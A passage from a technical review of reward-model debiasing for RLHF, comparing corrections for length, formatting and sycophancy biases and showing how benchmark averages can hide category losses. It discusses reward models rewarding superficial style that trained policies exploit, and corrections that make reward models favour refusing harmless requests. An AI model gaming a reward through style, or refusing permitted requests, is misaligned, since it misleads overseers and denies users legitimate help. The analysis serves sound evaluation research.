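Two answers then have identical values at the selected neurons, however much they differ in style. The researchers considered seven values of k for each of the five biases, or 16,807 combinations, and used a search algorithm to try 100 of them. Unlike separate tuning, joint tuning can compensate for some interactions. The final edit changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, which has 7 billion.

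Benchmark accuracy barely changed. On RewardBench pairs where the better answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 89.34% to 89.42% for GRM and from 77.93% to 78.02% for FsfairX. These percentages are consistent with a set of 1,210 pairs, which would make each gain a single pair.

On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell from 90.68% to 89.61% for GRM and from 75.63% to 74.91% for FsfairX. The researchers suggest that the edits may have interacted to cause the drop. But the percentages are consistent with a set of 279 pairs on which GRM got three more wrong and FsfairX two more, and differences that small could easily be chance. Editing only the paragraph neurons would have tested the researchers' explanation, but they report no such result on this benchmark.

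In a larger sample, the researchers used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts. With GRM, the joint edit reduced the share of pairs in which the best answer was longer from 54.9% to 51.7%, and the share in which it had more exclamation marks from 67.6% to 61.9%. The share for bold text barely changed. With FsfairX, the shares for length, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text all rose slightly.

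The study's closest test of interaction is an experiment that leaves out one correction at a time. The researchers labelled preference pairs with FsfairX and trained Llama 3 8B on them by direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use the reward model once the pairs are labelled. They then compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

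| Biases corrected | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.78% | 49.74% |
| All five | 39.49% | 51.19% |
| All except length | 37.10% | 49.83% |
| All except paragraphs | 38.20% | 50.89% |
| All except overlap | 40.02% | 50.24% |
| All except exclamation marks | 37.06% | 50.21% |
| All except bold text | 38.38% | 50.06% |

If the effects were additive, the drops in length-controlled win rate from leaving out each correction in turn would sum to the total gain from all five. The drops sum to 6.69 points, but the total gain is only 1.71, which suggests that the corrections reinforce one another rather than interfere. However, the result for all five corrections counts four times in this comparison, so a single training run that scored 1.2 points too high would explain the whole excess. Without repeated runs, this is weak evidence of a positive interaction.

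CIRM may also avoid side effects because its corrections are small. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 on GRM's labels, subtracting a fixed amount per character from the reward shortened the answers by 22% but raised the average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66. With CIRM, the average was 0.49, but the answers were only 2% shorter.

### Training on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied biases toward length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, but corrected only three of them together. They fine-tuned four reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to include a bias. They then measured skew (how often a reward model scores the more biased of two answers higher) and miscalibration (how often its choice differs from that of most human judges).

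When the researchers corrected each bias separately, miscalibration fell for length, jargon and vagueness but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. They attribute the increases to overcorrection. Before the correction, the reward models already chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often. Both increases were well within the margin of error, but the researchers pooled only the data for the three biases that had improved. The joint test therefore leaves out the two corrections that seemed most likely to cause problems.

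The table shows changes in percentage points from the original reward models.

| Bias | Skew, corrected alone | Skew, corrected jointly | Miscalibration, corrected alone | Miscalibration, corrected jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −14.9 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | about −24 | −17.0 | −15.1 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | about −22 | −22.7 | −17.9 |

The joint model kept nearly all of the correction for length and jargon, and about three-quarters of the correction for vagueness. It still chose long answers more often than people did (45.2% versus 33.7% of the time), so the length correction had not gone too far. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9% on average.

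The smaller effect on vagueness may reflect less training data rather than interference. The joint training set had only 500 rewritten pairs for each bias, while the separate corrections used 1,000 for length, 1,000 for vagueness and 750 for jargon. A fair comparison would use the same number of pairs for each bias in joint and separate training. The measurements are also imprecise, because the tests used 100 questions per bias. The 95% confidence interval for the separate vagueness correction runs from −43.2 to −16.5 points, which easily includes the joint result.

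Some necessary comparisons are missing here too. For example, the researchers do not report whether training against jargon also changed the preference for length. If it reduced that preference, the separate effects on length would add up to more than the length correction alone, and the joint model would have fallen further short of the sum than the table suggests.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Biases corrected together | Joint model compared with the original | Evidence of interaction |
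|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Length and an added sycophantic phrase | Higher RM-Bench total and lower length correlation; less effect from the phrase only at 80% contamination | Loses part of each separate gain; interference is likely but its size is uncertain |
| Fein and colleagues | Length, position, uncertainty and confidence | About one point less accurate | None measurable in accuracy; not reported for the biases |
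| *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks and bold text | Some biases lower in one reward model, almost no change in the other | Corrections may help one another, but noise could explain this |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Length, jargon and vagueness | All three biases lower, with RewardBench accuracy down by about 0.9% | None measurable; a weaker vagueness correction may reflect fewer examples |

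## Does reducing reliance on length cost safety or reasoning accuracy?

Correcting for length can reduce accuracy even when it is the only correction applied. The clearest losses occur with crude corrections, such as a fixed penalty per character, and on tests in which people preferred the longer answer. Better-fitted corrections mostly leave maths scores unchanged or raise them slightly. There is much less evidence about safety, because the published scores combine prompts that a chatbot should refuse with prompts it should answer.

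### One slope for every kind of prompt

The simplest length corrections change the score by the same amount for every extra hundred words, whatever the prompt. But a harmful request often calls for a short refusal, and a maths problem often calls for a long worked solution. In this invented example, the reward model ranks both pairs of responses correctly before the correction.

| Prompt | Answer | Words | Original reward | Corrected reward |
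|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refusal (right) | 100 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Harmful request | Compliance (wrong) | 200 | 1 | −1.4 |
| Maths problem | Brief solution (wrong) | 300 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Maths problem | Worked solution (right) | 400 | 5 | 0.2 |

The best-fitting line through the four original rewards rises by 1.2 points per 100 words, but the reward falls by 1 point per 100 words on the harmful request and rises by 1 point on the maths problem. The line is steep mainly because the maths answers are both longer and higher-scoring than the others. Subtracting this line from the rewards increases the refusal's lead from 1 point to 2.2 and puts the wrong maths solution ahead of the right one. It also reduces the pooled correlation between reward and length to zero, so a developer who checked only that number would think the correction had worked.

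Fitting a separate slope for each kind of prompt would not help here. Within each pair, length perfectly separates the right answer from the wrong one, so the correction would also remove the signal of correctness and leave both pairs tied. The developer needs to know how length affects the score among equally good answers.

Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts a fitted curve. They acknowledge that their assumption may fail on some subsets of prompts, such as a set that all ask for concise answers. They add a multiplier that controls how much of the curve to subtract, but it is the same for every prompt.

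### Losses where the longer answer wins

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured how much two length corrections reduce performance on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. One correction balances the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length difference. The other is the two-headed method *ODIN*. Their results table also includes their own method, ALBM. All four reward models started from Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model.

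| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures when the longer answer won | Failures when the shorter answer won | How often it picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 60% |

The calculation in the last column assumes that annotators preferred the longer answer in 59% of the test pairs, as the uncorrected model's accuracy and failure rates imply.

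Balancing the data and using *ODIN* each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on pairs where the longer answer had won. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and the rest "length-neutral", but they sorted them only by whether the longer answer won, not by what the prompt asked for. Any reward model that relies less on length will therefore tend to fail more often on length-sensitive pairs and less often on length-neutral ones. A rule that always picked the longer answer would never fail on length-sensitive pairs and would score about 59% overall, the same as the model trained on balanced data.

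The lower accuracy is a real loss of signal if the annotators chose longer answers for their useful detail, but not if the length itself swayed them. Giving the two groups equal weight removes the advantage of preferring length. Accuracy is then 58.2% without a correction, 59.2% with balanced data and 57.9% with *ODIN*, so the loss almost disappears. But equal weighting also removes any accuracy gained from useful information that length carries.

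*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports a similar shift for its curve-fitting method, FiMi-RM. The test pairs came from Anthropic's dialogue data, and the longer answer was preferred in 58% of them.

| Base model | Correction | Accuracy when the longer answer won | Accuracy when the shorter answer won | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
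| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than a point, even though the labels favoured longer answers. This is evidence that reducing reliance on length doesn't have to reduce accuracy on dialogue, but the study has no separate scores for maths or safety.

The loss in accuracy may well differ between subjects. When Bu and colleagues tested their WebGPT-trained models on another sample of Anthropic's dialogue data, balancing the data lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points and using *ODIN* lowered it by only 0.3. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 54.2% with balancing and 54.4% with *ODIN*. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing a loss in reasoning accuracy, though longer answers may also have an undeserved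 advantage on a technical forum.

### A length weight for each prompt

ALBM lets the influence of length vary with the prompt. Its score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Here q is the score from a quality head, l is the score from a length head, and w(x) is a weight that a third head computes from the prompt alone. Training separates the quality and length heads much as *ODIN* does, and pushes their weight vectors toward being perpendicular.

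Suppose the length head scores the longer of two answers 2 points higher. For a prompt that asks for a simple explanation "like I'm five", w(x) might be 0.8, which gives the longer answer a bonus of 1.6 points. For a factual question about why garlic tastes spicy, w(x) might be 0.1, which gives a bonus of only 0.2. The weights are invented, but the prompts resemble those Bu and colleagues use to illustrate the difference.

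On WebGPT, ALBM picked the longer answer in about 60% of pairs, almost exactly as often as the annotators did. But its pooled correlation between reward and length was −0.02, closer to zero than with either of the other corrections, so the pooled correlation is again a poor indicator of how the model ranks answers to the same prompt.

The gain in accuracy over the uncorrected model was only one point, and it did not hold up well elsewhere:

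| Test | No correction | Balanced data | *ODIN* | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| WebGPT, Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| WebGPT, Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

ALBM beat the other two corrections in all four tests but lost to the uncorrected model in three. It seems to avoid most of the loss caused by a uniform correction, without reliably improving on the uncorrected model. It also learns w(x) from the same labels as the rest of the model, so if annotators reward padding on one kind of prompt, ALBM can learn to reward it there too.

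Bu and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the uncorrected reward. The *ODIN* policy lost more often than it won on length-sensitive prompts (40% to 26%) but won more often than it lost on length-neutral ones (30% to 22%). The ALBM policy won more often than it lost on both (40% to 30% and 34% to 26%). GPT-4o's judgments may be biased toward longer answers, and ALBM's answers averaged 228 tokens against *ODIN*'s 206, so length could explain part of ALBM's advantage.

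### Correct maths answers that are too long

Fein and colleagues designed a maths test that avoids biased labels, because a program can check the answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

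| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Gap | Gap after removing the length direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was verbose. If curation against verbosity caused this, then overcorrection harmed reasoning. But Fein and colleagues did not train the same model with and without curation, so other differences in training could be responsible. The verbose rewrites could also contain new mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise.

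Removing the length direction improved accuracy on maths. In the newer models, it raised accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and changed accuracy on concise ones by less than a point. The correction reduced reliance on length by removing a penalty on long answers.

Results from the same models show how a correlation pooled across prompt types can mislead. On RewardBench 2, which mixes many kinds of prompt, the four newer models' rewards correlated positively with length, from 0.27 to 0.47. A developer who saw only those figures might subtract points for length, which would penalise verbose maths solutions even more. For the AllenAI model, removing the length direction shrank the maths gap but raised the pooled correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, so a developer who judged the correction by the pooled correlation alone would think it had failed.

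### Effects on trained policies

A reward model's errors matter most when they change the policy trained on it. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 20,000 general prompts with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table compares the model before PPO with policies trained on three rewards: an undebiased public reward model from Skywork, a reward with a fixed length penalty of 0.001 per unit of length, and their length-debiased reward, DIR. All scores are percentages.

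| Benchmark | Before training | Undebiased reward | Fixed penalty | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.9 | 84.6 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 72.3 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 72.6 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 64.5 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 67.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 70.1 | 68.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 66.5 | 53.9 | 78.9 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 32.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 55.9 |
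| Average of all nine benchmarks | 62.8 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 66.2 |

The fixed penalty lowered scores by about 8 points on maths, 7 on academic knowledge and 10 on programming, relative to the starting model. A gain of 12 points on RACE offset much of this in the average. The scores may have fallen because the penalty trained the policy to skip intermediate steps that it needed to reach the right answer, but this is a guess, since the researchers don't report how long its solutions were.

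DIR kept or improved the scores on maths, reasoning and programming. The RACE score fell from 66.5% to 62.0% with DIR, but it fell further, to 53.9%, with the undebiased reward. The drop therefore seems to come from this round of training rather than from the length correction.

Some of the score changes may have little to do with ability. Training on general prompts probably did not teach the model enough trivia to raise its TriviaQA score by 23 points. Much of that gain, and perhaps the large swings on RACE, could come from changes in how the model phrased its answers, which could affect whether the scoring program accepted them. Each score also comes from a single training run.

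The damage from the fixed penalty did not recur with a second starting model, a version of Llama 3 8B that had not yet been through RLHF. The penalty raised that model's GSM8K score from 74.8% to 77.2%, left MMLU at 54.5% and raised the nine-benchmark average from 55.7% to 56.5%. The average was slightly higher with the undebiased reward, at 56.9%, and reached 59.3% with DIR.

A fixed length penalty has unpredictable effects, partly because reward models use very different scales. Huang and colleagues subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of several reward models on RewardBench. The penalty was far too small for Eurus-RM-7B, whose scores span hundreds of points, and the rank correlation between its reward and length stayed at 0.31. In another model, which had almost no length preference, the penalty created a bias against length, and the correlation went from −0.04 to −0.30.

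They also trained policies by direct preference optimisation on pairs that two reward models had labelled. Compared with the starting models, average accuracy on eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Starting model and reward model | Original reward | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | −2.2 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | −1.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
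| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | −4.8 | −3.2 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | −8.4 | −6.4 | −5.4 |

Training lowered the average benchmark score in every case, but by less with either length correction. A length correction therefore need not reduce general ability, and even the crude penalty can help at a suitable strength. But Huang and colleagues report only averages, so scores on individual benchmarks may have moved in opposite directions.

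### Category scores of corrected reward models

Li and colleagues report separate RM-Bench scores, in percent, for the uncorrected and length-only models from their experiment on length and sycophancy.

| Contamination | Length penalty | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 66.6 | 64.2 | 53.7 | 84.5 |
| 40% | Yes | 66.9 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| 80% | No | 65.4 | 63.7 | 53.1 | 80.9 |
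| 80% | Yes | 68.9 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 87.2 |

Maths and code barely changed, and safety improved by 4.6 and 6.4 points. The penalty was mild, but a much stronger one did not clearly hurt these categories either. In the separate length-only experiment on cleaner data, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered maths and safety by 0.2 points each and raised code by 1.2. Because RM-Bench mixes Easy and Hard pairs, a blanket preference for short answers does little to raise the score.

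RewardBench gives higher scores to reward models that prefer shorter answers. According to Huang and colleagues, always choosing the shorter answer would score 60% overall and 90% on Chat-Hard, the category of difficult conversations. Their curve-fitting correction raised the scores of 33 reward models by 2.9 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −1.0 to +9.0. The average gain was largest, at 3.1 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the fitted curve, which makes the correlation between length and reward negative and so favours short answers.

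The overall score is the average of four categories, so a 2.9-point gain could come from a gain of about 12 points on Chat-Hard alone. Huang and colleagues found that reward models with a stronger preference for length gained more on Chat-Hard, but they don't report separate scores for safety or reasoning. Both could therefore have fallen slightly even though the average rose.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

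A reward model can make two kinds of safety error. It may prefer a response that helps with a crime, or it may prefer a refusal of a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Because refusals are often short, lowering the reward for long answers can reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

Correcting for length could make the reward model favor refusing the harmless question. Suppose a helpful answer is 100 words longer than a refusal and scores 1 point more. Subtracting 1.2 points per 100 words, the slope from the invented example, puts the refusal ahead by 0.2 points. The same subtraction widened the correct refusal's lead on the harmful request, so accuracy on harmful requests would hold steady or improve while the policy learned to refuse too much.

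RM-Bench's safety score combines harmful and harmless requests, so the gains that Li and colleagues report could hide a loss on one of them. If the two were equally common, a rise of 6.4 points could mean a gain of 6.4 on each, or a gain of about 15 on harmful requests and a loss of 2 on harmless ones. Li and colleagues did not test their trained policies on a safety benchmark. RewardBench 2 also covers safety, but Fein and colleagues report only overall accuracy on it.

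A link between length debiasing and excessive refusal is therefore plausible, but these experiments did not test it. Zhang and colleagues' penalty on bold text lowered a safety score, but the drop disappeared when they regrouped the training batches.

The direction of the effect should also depend on the reward model's original bias. If a model favours long answers, removing that bias raises the scores of short refusals relative to longer answers. The newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long maths solutions. If they also penalise long answers to sensitive questions, correcting this would raise the score of detailed help relative to a short refusal, which is good for harmless questions but risky for harmful ones. The effect could reverse for refusals that are long because they explain the danger or suggest an alternative.

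## How can an average score hide losses in one category?

A benchmark's overall score averages accuracy over categories such as chat, maths and safety. A corrected reward model can therefore score higher overall while becoming less accurate in one category. We call a fall in accuracy on one kind of prompt a category regression, regardless of the average. The chance of spotting one depends on how the benchmark weights its categories and how many prompts each contains.

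### How three benchmarks compute their scores

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench. Its four main categories contain 2,985 preference pairs: 358 in Chat, 456 in Chat-Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. Every pair within a category counts equally, except in Reasoning, where maths and code each make up half the score. The four categories have equal weight in the average, so one Chat pair moves it about as much as two Safety pairs or four Reasoning pairs. A fifth category of older test sets counts half as much, but debiasing studies often leave it out.

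The Safety category has 490 prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 250 that it should answer. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 66%. A 1-point gain on the first group offsets a loss of almost 2 points on the second.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from new human prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark's 1,865 cases cover factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties category, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones. *Beyond Rubrics* excludes ties, so its averages are not directly comparable with averages over all six categories.

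*RM-Bench* (2024) varies style separately from correctness. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, each prompt comes with three correct and three wrong answers, in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. A language model wrote the plainer versions from the formatted one. Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
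|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Style favours the correct answer in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer in Hard ones and neither in Normal ones.

### A higher average with a lower chat score

Attempts to remove formatting bias provide the clearest example of a hidden loss. Zhang and colleagues showed that very little data can create this bias. After they deleted all training pairs containing bold text, the bold version of an otherwise identical answer won 57.5% of comparisons. Adding pairs that labelled the bold version as the winner, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised this to 88.0%.

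Li and colleagues used the same setup to test DIR, their information-based penalty. The training set had 71,600 ordinary pairs, plus small sets of pairs that falsely favoured bold text or lists. The table compares DIR with an uncorrected model, a model trained after deleting pairs with formatted answers, and Zhang and colleagues' two-headed model. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the unweighted mean of the four categories.

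| Reward model | Bold wins | List wins | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 84.5 |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 | 78.4 |
| Two-headed model | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| DIR | 51.2 | 52.0 | 93.0 | 80.1 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 88.7 |

DIR raised the mean by 4.2 points, but its Chat score fell by 5.3. The error rate on Chat rose from 1.7% to 7.0%. Both studies removed the few pairs in which only one answer had the formatting, but if nearly all of the 358 pairs remained, the number of mistakes rose from about 6 to 25. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts.

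The figures for the other three models are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for reward models built on Llama 3 8B, but Li and colleagues built theirs on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the gains and losses could therefore come from the newer base model rather than the correction.

Still, a model that relies less on surface features could plausibly show this pattern. Many Chat pairs compare a strong language model's answer with a much weaker one's, so the better answer often has the more impressive style. About 70% of Chat-Hard pairs are adversarial, and in some of these the wrong answer looks good but addresses a different question.

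Deleting the formatted pairs also removed the bias, but accuracy fell in all four categories, by 3.7 to 7.6 points, so the mean reflects the losses in this case. The deletion removed 57% of the training pairs, which is probably why the model got worse. Deleting the same number of pairs at random would have tested this.

Even when an average falls, it can hide which categories lost the most. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of their list penalty to 0.2, without regrouping the training batches, the average was 4.1 points lower than with no correction. Safety was 6.8 points lower and Reasoning only 0.3.

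Averaging over biases causes the same problem. Zhang and colleagues compared FsfairX with a version that other researchers had retrained on debiased data. Across six patterns, the win rate's average distance from 50% fell from 24 to 21 points. The win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the win rate for lists moved further from 50%, rising from 68.5% to 84%.

### How a loss disappears in the average

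RM-Bench's official score is the equal-weight average of its chat, code, maths and safety scores, with the two groups in the safety score weighted by their number of prompts. The table compares this with an average that weights every prompt equally.

| Category | Prompts | Share if every prompt counts equally | Share of official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 9.7% | 25.0% |
| Code | 228 | 17.2% | 25.0% |
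| Maths | 529 | 39.9% | 25.0% |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | 11.8% | 8.9% |

Suppose a correction lowers accuracy by 6 points on the 157 prompts that a chatbot should answer. If every prompt counts equally, the average falls by only 0.7 points, and a gain of 1.8 points on maths cancels the loss. The official score falls by 0.5 points, and maths has to gain 2.1 points to cancel the loss. Even a separate safety score would stay the same if accuracy on the prompts that should be refused rose by 3.3 points.

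Wang and colleagues report a much larger hidden loss. They reweighted 74,508 training pairs to make a reward model better on Hard comparisons and worse on Easy ones, since a strong Easy score partly reflects reliance on style. If a pair's weight was negative, they swapped its winner and loser. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five training runs on Gemma 2 9B. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

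| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three | Effect on official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +1.1 | +36.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Maths | −11.4 | −2.2 | +13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Should refuse | −6.3 | +0.7 | +2.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Should answer | −44.1 | −16.8 | +14.2 | −15.6 | −1.4 |

The overall score fell by just 0.4 points, from 66.9% to 66.4% (both scores are rounded). But on harmless prompts where the helpful answer was more elaborate than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to chance. A correction for style can therefore make a reward model favour refusing harmless requests, which is consistent with the arithmetic of length penalties.

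The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method gave these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. The weight was negative for 27% of them, so training favored the refusal instead. When the researchers reset all 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the 44.1-point loss shrank to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard comparisons remained.

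They also tried setting a separate target for each category. Accuracy on the Easy should-answer comparisons fell by only 1.7 points, and the overall RM-Bench score rose by 1.7. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the first version. A developer who looked only at RM-Bench, even category by category, would have preferred the version with separate targets, even though it did worse on RewardBench 2.

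### Where a bias helps and where it misleads

We can divide any set of preference pairs into bias-aligned pairs, in which a bias favours the right answer, and bias-opposed pairs, in which it favours the wrong one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does this for each of its five features. RM-Bench's Easy and Hard comparisons are the equivalent for style.

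A simple model shows why accuracy on the two subsets tends to move in opposite directions. Suppose the correct answer's lead in score is

lead = q + s

where q comes from content and s from style. Let q vary across prompts with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution. If the reward model gives the more elaborate answer a bonus of 0.7, then s is +0.7 on Easy comparisons, 0 on Normal ones and −0.7 on Hard ones. Accuracy is 92%, 76% and 50% respectively. Removing the bonus brings all three to 76%. Easy accuracy falls by 16 points and Hard accuracy rises by 26, although the model judges content exactly as well as before.

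The average rises by only 3 points, from 73% to 76%. It also doesn't show the direction of a bias, since a penalty of 0.7 on elaborate answers would swap the Easy and Hard figures and leave the average at 73%.

Something similar happened to FsfairX when the researchers behind the neuron-editing method, CIRM, compared several corrections on RM-Bench:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
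|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The fitted curve left the overall score unchanged but reversed the bias. The corrected model scored 20 points lower when the correct answer was more elaborate than when it was plainer. CIRM avoided the trade-off on this reward model, but mainly because it changed very little.

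Average accuracy also depends on the mix of pairs. RM-Bench has as many Easy comparisons as Hard ones, so the fitted curve's 29-point loss on Easy and 30-point gain on Hard nearly cancel. If the more elaborate answer were correct in 60% of pairs, roughly the rate for longer answers in many preference datasets, the same two changes would lower average accuracy by 5 points. On a benchmark where the shorter answer is usually correct, the average would rise and the correction would look successful.

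A fall on the bias-aligned subset therefore doesn't prove that a correction did harm. Normal comparisons are more informative because style favours neither answer. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy on Normal should-answer comparisons fell by 16.8 points, which the loss of a style bonus cannot explain. The Easy score also ended up well below the Hard score, which is a sign of overcorrection.

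Style can still affect a model's choices when its Easy and Hard scores are equal. In the same experiment, chat accuracy ended at 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard comparisons, but 74.3% on Normal ones. This may be because the model still rewarded elaborate answers on some prompts and penalised them on others. The two effects would cancel out on average but cause mistakes on both Easy and Hard comparisons.

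### Distinguishing a real loss from noise

Breaking the score down by category exposes hidden losses but leaves fewer prompts for each estimate. If a reward model is right on 85% of 157 independent prompts, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 157) = 0.028

The 95% confidence interval is about ±5.6 points, compared with ±1.9 for all 1,327 RM-Bench prompts. The nine comparisons per prompt narrow the interval less than nine independent comparisons would, because they reuse the same question and much of the same content.

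A paired test can detect smaller changes because it compares two models prompt by prompt. Suppose the original model is right on 133 of the 157 prompts and the corrected one on 124, a fall of 5.7 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 4.3 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the models disagree on only 13 prompts, with the original right on 11 and the corrected one right on 2. If the correction made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 2.2% of the time.

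Comparing the models on the same prompts helps less when they disagree often. With 30 prompts lost and 21 gained, the net fall is still nine, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 26% of the time. Small edits to a finished reward model are therefore easier to test than retraining, which can change many rankings.

Paired tests require results for each prompt, which papers rarely print. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* dataset includes them for 188 tested systems.

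Even a paired test of two models ignores variation between training runs. When Wang and colleagues retrained the uncorrected model with five random seeds, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.0 points on Hard should-answer comparisons, compared with 1.2 points on all Hard comparisons. A regression in one small category could therefore come from an unlucky run.

Testing more categories also makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a correction that changes nothing has a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm in five independent tests. Testing each of RM-Bench's five categories at all three levels of difficulty raises the chance to 54%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1% for five categories. The 11-to-2 split above would no longer count as significant, so the stricter threshold also makes real losses easier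 to miss.

### What a five-point margin allows

Fein and colleagues tested their combined edit for non-inferiority. An ordinary test checks whether there is enough evidence of a loss, and a small or noisy experiment can easily fail to provide it. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the loss is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data must rule this out. On RewardBench 2, the measured loss averaged 0.8 percentage points over the five reward models, and a paired test with a margin of five points rejected a loss that large (p < 0.001).

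This is good evidence against a large fall in overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. The researchers chose five points because that was roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. A correction could therefore move a model down several places and still pass.

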